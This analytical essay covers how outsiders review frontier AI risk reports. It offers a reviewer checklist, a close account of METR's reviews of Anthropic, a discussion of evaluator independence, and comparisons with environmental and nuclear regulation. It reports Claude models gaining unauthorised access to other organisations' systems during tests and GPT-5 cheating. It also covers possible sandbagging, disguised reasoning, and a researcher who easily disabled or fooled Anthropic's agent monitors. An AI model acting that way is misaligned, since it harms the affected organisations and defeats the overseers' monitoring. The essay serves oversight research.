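| 9. Contrary results | Which results would have changed the conclusion, and did the developer decide this before testing? | No |
| 10. Safeguards | Who tried to defeat each important safeguard, and how often did they succeed? | No |
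| 11. Objections | What are the strongest objections, including those from staff, and how does the developer answer each one? | No |
| 12. Residual risk | How large is the remaining risk in absolute terms, who would suffer the harm, and who accepts the risk and why? | Yes |
| 13. Expiry | When does the conclusion expire, what would end it sooner, and what has changed since the last report? | No |
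| 14. Summary | Does the summary include the limitations that could change the decision? | No |

For each item, the reviewer records "adequate", "partly adequate" or "inadequate" with a page reference, or one of the four entries for absent information. A gate fails if the answer is inadequate or absent. If the developer has withheld the answer to a gate, someone independent must see it before the document can pass. Two people should complete the list separately, compare their answers and then write the two verdicts.

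DeepMind's safety case for scheming would fail at least the gates on the decision, the claim and the residual risk if it were used to justify deployment. DeepMind would then have more to explain before anyone relied on the document, but the failure would not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

Some of the questions still require judgement. Item 6 is the hardest, and a non-specialist may need help with it. Replacing it with an easier question, such as whether the document contains a diagram of the argument, would be a mistake, because an invalid argument can still have a neat diagram.

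### Box-ticking and writing to the checklist

A reviewer can complete all 14 items without thinking hard about any of them. Barrett and colleagues worry about safety cases that serve only as a "compliance deliverable", and a checklist could make this problem worse by replacing a difficult judgement with a form to fill in.

Counting failures can be misleading, as a self-assessment on the web page for Anthropic's policy shows (Anthropic, 2026). In 2024 the company found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that both problems posed minimal risk, and each would count as one failure on a simple compliance form. But the delay had given staff time to improve the tests, whereas weak elicitation can make a dangerous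 model look safe.

Under Anthropic's current policy, a third party reviews about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the outcomes were good. That is worth checking, but a company could pass the review with a risk report whose conclusion is wrong.

Developers will also write with the checklist in mind. Much of this is desirable, and McCaslin and colleagues encourage it by providing a template and model answers. If a developer adds experts' scores only because STREAM requires them, the reader still benefits. But some answers are easy to write and hard to check. For example, STREAM requires a report to describe notable disagreements over the results. A developer can get full credit by writing that there were none and explaining how it would have handled them, and an outsider can't tell whether anybody disagreed.

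Reviewers can ask for evidence that is hard to fabricate. Barrett and colleagues suggest representative logs, examples of failures or near misses, and evidence that staff applied the safeguards in the setting described. Reviewers could also withhold a few questions until the developer has submitted the document, and end every review by asking for the most important problem that the checklist doesn't cover.

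A checklist for documents won't catch a developer that rigs the test. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. A well-written report on those tests would still have been false. Catching this kind of deception requires access to the system or an insider who is willing to talk.

### Review by AI models

AI models could do a lot of the tedious work. A model can search hundreds of pages for each checklist item in minutes, compare the figures in the summary with those in the appendices, and list every safeguard that has changed since the last report. If it has to give page references, a person can quickly check what it claims to have found, though claims that something is missing take longer to check.

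An AI reviewer may share the faults of the system it reviews. Anthropic expects that highly capable models might do much of the research behind risk assessments and also be good at deceiving people and obscuring evidence. In that case, it recommends that developers apply very high standards of evidence and carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated that evidence. A developer should not rely on a model to review its own safety case. Another company's model would be better, although it could still overlook the same things if its training was similar.

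People may also trust the AI reviewer too much. Suppose, for illustration, that it misses 10% of serious gaps and a person working alone misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 2%. But if the person reads the AI's approval first and then overlooks 60% of the gaps it missed, together they miss 6%. The person should therefore record their own answers before seeing the AI's.

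STREAM's criteria for automatically grading test answers would suit AI reviewers too. They require a report to state which model did the grading, how it was modified and instructed, and whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automatic graders. A review team could also delete required passages from old safety documents and see whether the AI notices. If it caught all 50 deletions in a test, the rule of three suggests it would miss fewer than about 6% of similar ones. But a missing passage is much easier to spot than a false premise in a plausible argument, so people should still decide the gate items.

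## What outside reviewers of AI risk reports could see, and what they found

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or parts of them. In each, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall estimate of the risk but raised objections. How much weight these findings deserve depends on what METR's staff could see and what Anthropic allowed them to publish, both of which changed considerably over that period.

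### Five reviews of one company

The first two reviews were about sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a similar argument for Claude Opus 4.6. The other three reviews each covered one section of a longer risk report. Two were on automated R&D, in which AI models take over research and development, and one was on misalignment.

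| Review | Subject | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights over publication | Verdict on the document | Verdict on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, written answers, staff interviews | Redacted its own report and asked METR to comment on the redactions | Disagreement on some details | Agreed it was very low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, answers to questions | Not stated in METR's summary | Evidence mostly clear, several subclaims weak | Agreed it was very low but not negligible |
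| May 2026 | Automated R&D (February Risk Report) | The report and some non-public material | Not stated in METR's summary | Evidence inadequate for the conclusion | Agreed it was very low |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment (August Risk Report) | The internal report only | Could veto or redact, but did neither | Doubts about the method | Agreed it was low |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated R&D (August Risk Report) | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact any non-public information | Early-warning threshold plausibly crossed | Agreed it was low |

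The verdict for 20 October comes from thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which describes METR as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. For the 2025 review, an Anthropic researcher recalled in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that METR disagreed on some details but accepted the conclusion. An internal team that Anthropic had asked for a critique reached much the same view.

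METR had more information in March than the public did. Anthropic supplied five passages that were missing from the public version and answered over two dozen questions, according to METR (2026). The reviewers also used METR's own estimates of the length of software tasks that Claude models can complete.

Their main disagreement was about Anthropic's alignment assessment, which looks for signs that a model has harmful aims. METR worried that the results were less reliable because a model might recognise the tests. It also knew of some misaligned behaviour, none of it severe, that the assessment had missed. Even mild misses are a reason to test the assessment before relying on it. METR recommended that Anthropic investigate test recognition further, and also whether a model might disguise misaligned reasoning.

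### The May 2026 review

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk, and gave several reasons.

One was that too few people had taken part. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether its model can do a researcher's job, and all 20 say no. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 15% of its staff would say yes. With 1,000 researchers, that leaves room for 150 who have seen the model do the job. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the company picked the 20 at random.)

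METR also criticised the survey's framing and its lack of granular answers. If employees could choose only between "it could replace me" and "it couldn't", someone who works twice as fast with the model would have to choose the second, and the company wouldn't learn about the speedup. METR found a similar gap in Anthropic's overall argument, which didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Even a well-designed survey might not have helped much, because METR had found in earlier research that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

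Anthropic had also miscounted. One person left a question unanswered, and Anthropic's summary treated the missing answer as a no. In a small survey on a dangerous capability, a single yes can matter a lot, because that person may have found a way of using the model that their colleagues had not tried. The missing answer might well have been another no, but Anthropic couldn't know that, and readers of the summary couldn't tell that an answer was missing.

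METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. It also wanted Anthropic to report other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

If METR had relied only on the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because, since the release of Opus 4.6, its own evaluations had indicated that the model could not do R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. A review should end with separate verdicts on the document and its conclusion, and here the document was inadequate but the conclusion was probably true.

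METR published two versions of this review, one of the report as it first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR says readers should use the first, since it describes the document Anthropic actually submitted. In the second, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, even with the corrections they expected.

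### Agreement that depended on later events

The March review's favourable verdict has a similar weakness. METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

It was right to use this evidence, but nobody had it when Anthropic decided to release the model. METR's agreement is therefore better evidence for continuing to offer Opus 4.6 than for having released it. A reader who learns only that METR agreed in March or May could easily conclude that the original decision was well supported.

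Nobody had reported a major incident, but incidents can go unreported if nobody looks for them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January 2026, that involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic noticed the missed transcripts in August while assembling material for METR.

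This doesn't contradict METR's statement in March, which was about the public release. The January incident happened in a cybersecurity test that the organisers had connected to the internet by mistake, and Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. Still, a model in the same line had broken into a real system two months before METR's review, and Anthropic did not find out until five months after the review. The lack of known incidents was therefore weaker evidence than it must have seemed.

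Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than a lack of reports, although one Claude model was checking the work of others.

The fourth incident was discovered because an outside reviewer was about to receive the transcripts, before anyone at METR had read them. Review can therefore help uncover problems before reviewers read the records, because whoever has to hand over a complete set must check whether anything is missing.

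### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In November, the disagreement was about the early-warning threshold for automated R&D. Rodriguez, in the podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this threshold as the point where Anthropic's AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed it, while Anthropic did not believe in August that its models had.

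METR had far better evidence this time. It had spent about 11 weeks measuring how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the same day as the review. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it could use, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys, records of code and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR believed that the two Anthropic researchers it worked with most closely were the company's best-informed people on the subject. Anthropic refused a few requests because the information was too sensitive.

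METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. One piece of evidence was an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

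The threshold covers only the part of the speed-up that AI causes, so a doubling of the total rate is not quite enough to show that it has been crossed. Rodriguez gives METR's best guess for that part as about 80%. As a rough illustration, we can apply the 80% to the extra progress. If the total rate has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, just under the threshold. If the total has tripled, the figure is about 2.6 times, and if it has risen by only 30%, about 1.24 times. The threshold falls well inside that range, and the estimates are for October while the review concerned models from July, so "plausible" seems about right. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that, from her reading, the threshold had already been crossed.

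The answer matters even if the risk was low, because reaching the threshold is Anthropic's deadline for certain safeguards. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. These measures were therefore due in July if it reached the threshold that month.

A reader who compares the two risk reports also has to check how each one defines its thresholds. Between February and August, Anthropic changed its thresholds for both automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. It may have had good reasons, but "below the threshold" in one report doesn't necessarily mean the same thing in the other.

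### What the public did not get to see

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on the acceleration of the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted the document and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

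Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might have shown other companies how to develop AI faster, which would have increased the risk that worried METR.

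This argument is fair, since it would be odd for a safety review to publicly explain how to double the speed of AI research. But a company that cared only about its competitors would be expected to make the same argument, so the public can't learn much from hearing it. It would help if someone with no stake in Anthropic read the removed passages and judged whether each one had to be removed. Anthropic tried something close to this in 2025, when it showed METR everything it had redacted from the pilot report and asked for comments on whether the redactions were appropriate. It gave two reasons for the redactions: the danger of misuse, and commercial sensitivity that outweighed any public benefit (Anthropic, 2025).

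Most of the best evidence is missing, so readers have to trust METR's judgement much more than would be ideal, as METR acknowledges. They still don't have to trust it completely. Scripps News reports that METR's staff had some disagreements, and METR said that its understanding of what might slow further progress had changed several times as more detailed information arrived. A second group of experts could have reached a somewhat different view from the same data. thezvi suggested that Congress ask for the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

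McCandlish also said that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress, including where it stood against its policy. Readers can then check whether the company's estimate falls inside METR's range, although both will rest on the same internal data.

### Who picks the reviewers, and who decides what they can publish

Anthropic did not use its veto over the review of 20 October. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that none of these changes altered a conclusion. That can satisfy a reader who trusts METR, but the main problem with a veto is that it can keep other reviews from the public. Suppose reviewers write ten reports, two of them damning, and the company blocks one of those two. The public then sees nine honest reports, only one of which is damning.

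On 15 October, five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced different terms for future work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

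The company is setting up three levels of access.

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge this | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much like the second level | METR |

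SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, after a pilot review of the previous one. If its new review never appears, outsiders won't know whether SecureBio was slow or Anthropic refused. They will at least know that a review was supposed to happen, which is some protection.

McCandlish said that the work on acceleration began well before the new arrangement and was separate from it, so METR's November reports are not the arrangement's first results. Under the older terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it used that right heavily. Nobody will know how narrow the new redaction categories are until METR publishes something that Anthropic would have preferred to cut.

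The terms were also negotiated. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Private interviews seem particularly valuable, since an employee may be reluctant to criticise a safeguard in front of the manager who built it.

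Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report, lists what Anthropic asks of them: deep expertise, real independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. An evaluator that meets all four conditions may still be a little gentler than it should be if it wants to be invited back. One remedy would be for somebody else to choose the evaluators. Anthropic's oversight trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when thezvi commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought the trust should at least request one next time.

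METR and SecureBio have also reviewed single sections. A reviewer of one section can say that its argument is weak, but is badly placed to notice that the report leaves out an entire subject. thezvi found it odd that Anthropic had left cyberattacks out of its main categories of risk. This concern seems reasonable, given that Claude models had broken into four organisations' systems during tests, but it falls outside all three sections under review.

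### Faults that a reader of the document would miss

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post published the day after the 186-page document, points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and that the company retroactively worsened its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon. The rating for misalignment also rose, from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated R&D was "low" too, but the blogger thought Anthropic was less sure of it than before because its best tests had become saturated.

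Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing fact that outsiders could hardly have discovered. But anyone who had relied on its earlier rating had relied on a safeguard that was partly missing. Even careful reading would not have revealed this, because the earlier argument could have been valid and still rested on a false premise about whether a piece of software was working.

For M, the invented coding model, the equivalent mistake would be failing to connect the monitoring software to one of the company's code repositories. The safety case would still describe accurately how the software worked. A reviewer would find the mistake only by checking a full list of repositories to confirm that each had produced monitoring records, or by planting a harmful change in every repository.

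METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, with access to internal systems, and played the part of a misbehaving model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. But the researcher had the advantage of planning the attacks in private notes. If the monitors had been able to read those notes, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do what the researcher did.

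That conclusion depends on models thinking in text that the monitors can understand. In its March review, METR had asked Anthropic to look into misaligned reasoning that a model disguises. A model that could do this well would regain the researcher's advantage, so a decision-maker who knew only about the monitoring test would probably be too reassured.

### Reviews of other developers

Outsiders have published less on other companies' documents. Barrett and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's safety case for scheming, mostly from public material. METR published a summary of its advice to OpenAI on the risk assessment for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters anyone can download. METR (2025) reports that it also assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before that model's release in November 2025.

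Some results can look reassuring for a bad reason that often only the developer knows, so METR gave OpenAI what it called an assurance checklist for GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model were not misleading. An AI system also read through GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of the model cheating. This review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

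A checklist of this sort takes little effort, and it requires a company to state explicitly what it might otherwise leave out. If the answers later prove false, the company can't say that nobody asked. Reviewers still have to rely on the company's answers, though. METR could not have learned about Anthropic's classifier gap this way, because Anthropic would have answered honestly and been wrong.

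METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would deliberately cause harm. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. METR also wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but had no editorial control over the report. METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

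Here METR made its own case instead of reviewing a company's. It could choose its own questions rather than accept a company's list of threats, and it could ask all four companies the same questions, which makes comparison easier. But this kind of assessment does not show whether the companies understand their own risks. If Google's engineers had a false belief about their safeguards, METR might find the fault in the safeguards without learning of the belief. It makes sense to have both kinds of assessment, starting with a written argument from the developer.

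### How much assurance does a review give?

"Externally reviewed" can mean that three people read a document or that six people spent a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences clear, each giving more confidence than the one below. The levels range from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

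On this scale, the review of 20 October would hardly count, because METR saw only the report. METR's 11 weeks of work on acceleration would probably fall near the lower end. It was thorough, but it had a fixed end date and relied on figures that Anthropic's staff had spent a lot of time collecting. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic misled METR, but at the higher levels an auditor would not have to assume that the company was honest.

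The new arrangement is closer to continuous review, since people who work in an office every week can notice things that no one thought to put in a report. It probably would not withstand deliberate deception while reviewers cannot see some information.

### Too close, too small and without authority

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small for the job, and that it has no authority over the company.

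The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Donations fund it, and it accepts no payment for its evaluations. METR's *Featured Research* discloses that it does accept access to models and free use of them. It would be hard to run an evaluation organisation without these, so a company could punish an evaluator it finds inconvenient by answering its emails slowly.

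METR's record is some evidence about whether it reviews Anthropic independently. It agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk five times out of five, but this is only a weak reason for suspicion. If the risks really were low and an independent reviewer would agree 90% of the time, five agreements in a row would happen 59% of the time, compared with 100% for a captive reviewer that always agreed with the company about risk. In May, METR also told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which a captive reviewer would be much less likely to do. If an independent reviewer had a 50% chance of saying so and a captive one 10%, the two facts together would favour independence by about three to one. These numbers are guesses, and someone who thinks that captive reviewers often make small criticisms to look credible would choose different ones.

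The complaint about the team's size is more convincing. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Krell replies that banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Employee-level access also gives the evaluators as much to read as an employee has, and six people who try to keep up with it will have little time left to run their own tests.

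METR can't easily help the six. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six are working on, to protect the company's secrets. METR's changing view of what might slow progress at Anthropic also suggests that understanding even one question takes months. If the team had stopped after three weeks, it might have published a conclusion it no longer believes.

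Other security specialists quoted alongside Krell are more positive. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped it would become standard. He and Krell don't really disagree, since Krell also prefers six reviewers to none. Krell advises treating the arrangement as a pilot and watching whether the number of evaluators grows as the models become more capable.

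Accenture, a consulting company, could supply many more reviewers. Its AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this over five years. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, Accenture's other departments might have to explain the fault to clients who had just installed the model.

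On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies and should take no payment that depends on its findings. The first condition looks difficult for Accenture to meet, because it sells AI services. Nobody has suggested that its fee would depend on its findings.

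Anthropic answers that the work is too urgent to wait for a better source of money, and that in the long term the funding should be pooled or come from governments. It also sees Accenture's business as an advantage, because Accenture's staff know how companies use AI in practice. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the deal is not exclusive. Accenture will work with other developers, and Anthropic will work with other evaluators.

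Several evaluators with different weaknesses would be better than one. METR is small but takes no fee, while Accenture is large and is paid, so they would be unlikely to miss the same fault for the same reason. Having both helps only if both can publish. In October, Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights. Until this changes, the public will find it hard to check Accenture's work, even though Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest.

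The complaint that METR lacks authority has no good reply yet. METR's objections have some effect. Anthropic was expected to revise its February report after METR's review, and the request for transcripts led to the discovery of the January break-in. But METR can only publish, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change. Even if METR's six employees became convinced that Anthropic should stop using a model, Anthropic would still decide whether to stop.

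## What statutory review adds, and what stands in for it in AI

Unlike METR, a planning authority that finds a report inadequate can hold up the project until the developer improves it. This is the main advantage of statutory review, in which a law requires an assessment and gives a public body powers over it. AI laws have adopted some of the other powers.

### How the European Union reviews a quarry

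Under the European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2014), a company that wants to open a quarry of more than 25 hectares must submit an environmental impact report. Each country decides whether smaller quarries need one, either case by case or by setting its own thresholds. The assessment procedure has seven functions.

| Function | What the Directive requires |
|---|---|
| Duty to submit | The company describes the project, its likely significant effects, the safeguards and the alternatives it studied, with a non-technical summary |
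| Expertise | Competent experts write the report, and the authority has access to enough expertise to examine it |
| More information | The authority asks for anything missing that is directly relevant to its conclusion |
| Public comment | People have at least 30 days to comment on the report, while all options are still open |
| Reasons | The authority publishes its main reasons and explains how it dealt with the comments |
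| Refusal | The authority can refuse consent, or grant it with conditions and monitoring |
| Challenge | People with a sufficient interest, including environmental groups, can go to a court or another independent body |

These functions depend on each other. Suppose the quarry company uses the wrong formula to predict noise and takes no measurements at the local school. The school can point this out, and the authority can ask for new figures. If the authority ignores the school, it has to defend that decision in its published reasons and possibly in court. If the authority couldn't refuse consent, the company would have much less reason to produce the new figures.

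The Directive requires an authority to take the report and the comments into account, but the authority can still approve a harmful project if it decides that the benefits are worth the damage.

Some of the smaller rules would be useful in AI too. Before granting consent, the authority must be satisfied that its conclusion about the project's effects is still up to date. If a public body is both the developer and the authority, the country must separate the conflicting functions within it. An AI company could apply the same rule without a legal requirement, by not letting the executive responsible for a launch accept the safety case. The Directive also lets each country decide whether large projects built mainly to test a new method for up to two years need an assessment, instead of exempting them automatically. This is a better precedent for AI models in internal testing than Canada's blanket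 exclusion of test environments.

### Expert advice in the Netherlands

A local authority may not have the expertise to check a complicated report, or may badly want the project to go ahead. The Netherlands deals with this through its Commission for Environmental Assessment, an independent body founded in 1987. For each review, the Commission assembles a small group of experts to check whether the report contains the information the authority needs, then publishes their advice. Dutch law requires this review for some assessments, and authorities can request it for others.

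Like METR, the Commission has no power to stop a project, but it advises an authority that can and that must explain its decision. If the authority approved a project after the Commission had found a serious gap in the report, it would have to justify the approval publicly. METR's reviews would probably have more effect if an official had to answer them before a launch.

### What American courts check

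The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. *Landmark Supreme Court Decision Limits NEPA Review Scope*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that the Supreme Court considers NEPA a "purely procedural statute". An agency that honestly describes serious harm can still approve the project. In 2025 the Court made it harder to challenge how well an agency has described the harm.

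The case concerned a new 88-mile railway in the Uinta Basin in Utah. Environmental groups and a Colorado county argued that the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that authorised the line, had not examined the railway's effects closely enough. A lower court agreed, partly because the Board had not fully considered related projects at either end of the line, such as oil drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. According to ELR's case summary, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the Court held that NEPA did not require the Board to consider projects separate from the railway in time and place, and that the lower court had failed to give the Board the deference NEPA requires.

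Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) reports that deference is the "bedrock principle" for courts in such cases under the majority opinion, which five justices joined. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* adds that even if a court finds a violation and sends the analysis back, it does not always have to cancel the approval in the meantime.

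It is reasonable for judges to defer on technical questions. A judge is badly placed to decide whether DeepMind's tests would have caught a model that deliberately underperformed. But this means that a right to go to court can't compensate for an agency without expertise, because the court will mostly accept what the agency says. (The Environmental Protection Agency's old ratings gave judges and the public a second official opinion of a report, but they did not bind the agency that had written it.)

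The decision on separate projects would matter even more for AI. Other companies build products on a frontier model months after its release, and these products could cause much of the harm. An AI law that borrowed NEPA's limits might let a developer leave all of these products out of its report. Legislators should specify which later uses a developer has to consider.

### How Britain regulates nuclear safety cases

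In Britain, nobody can operate a nuclear power station without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The licence requires the operator to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. The regulator's own specialists examine parts of these safety cases against published principles. They can't check everything, so they concentrate on what matters most for safety. The operator remains responsible for safety even after the regulator agrees to its plans.

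This differs from environmental review because the regulator must judge whether the safety argument is good enough, as well as whether the report is complete. The regulator also keeps control after it grants the licence. For example, an operator that shuts a reactor down for periodic maintenance and inspection needs the regulator's consent to restart it.

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October 2026 without needing anyone's consent. The company may have been right that its new safeguards were sufficient, but no outsider could have made it wait for better evidence.

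Nuclear regulation would be hard to copy for AI. Nuclear inspectors can draw on decades of experience with a few well-understood reactor designs that change slowly. An AI regulator would have to assess systems whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and new ones would arrive every few months.

### The EU AI Act

Of the AI laws now in force, the EU AI Act comes closest to statutory review of a safety case. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories send a model report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, when they release a model. In the report, they have to explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which this justification would no longer hold.

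The AI Office can ask for more information and run its own evaluation of the model. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. Under the Act's original timetable, these enforcement powers applied from August 2026.

The developer doesn't have to wait for approval, however. A bad model report could lead to questions, an investigation and eventually the model's withdrawal, but the model could be in use until then. The public normally sees at most a summary, and has no right to comment before release. If the AI Office decides that a report is good enough, outsiders may never learn why.

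### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). When developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a report. They must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

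Neither law requires an official to judge, before a release, whether a framework is adequate. The state can act against a company that publishes nothing, lies or breaks its own rules. A company that publishes a vague framework and follows it is in a much stronger legal position than one that makes a precise promise and narrowly misses it. This could encourage vagueness, which also kept careless predictions from being caught in the British audit of environmental reports.

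Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028. The auditors will check whether developers comply with their safeguards. Such an audit would be good at finding a monitor that someone forgot to switch on, but it could miss that a monitor was incapable of catching sabotage.

Two California bills from 2025 were about the reviewers themselves. SB 813 proposed that private bodies certify AI developers under state supervision, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register makes it easier to exclude dishonest auditors, but it doesn't set a standard for how much evidence is enough.

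### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The US still has no comprehensive federal AI law, as *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) noted on 2 December. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the US House. The version introduced in July would require every frontier developer to publish a report when it deploys a new model. Larger developers would also have to publish a framework and pay for an annual audit of whether they followed it.

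The bill would also require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, both for released models and for those used internally.

"Adequate" means that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. In symbols, *p* × *L* must be smaller than *B*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *B* is the anticipated benefit. A verifier applying this rule could approve a release even when waiting would be better. The definition also doesn't require the people who bear the risk to receive any of the benefits.

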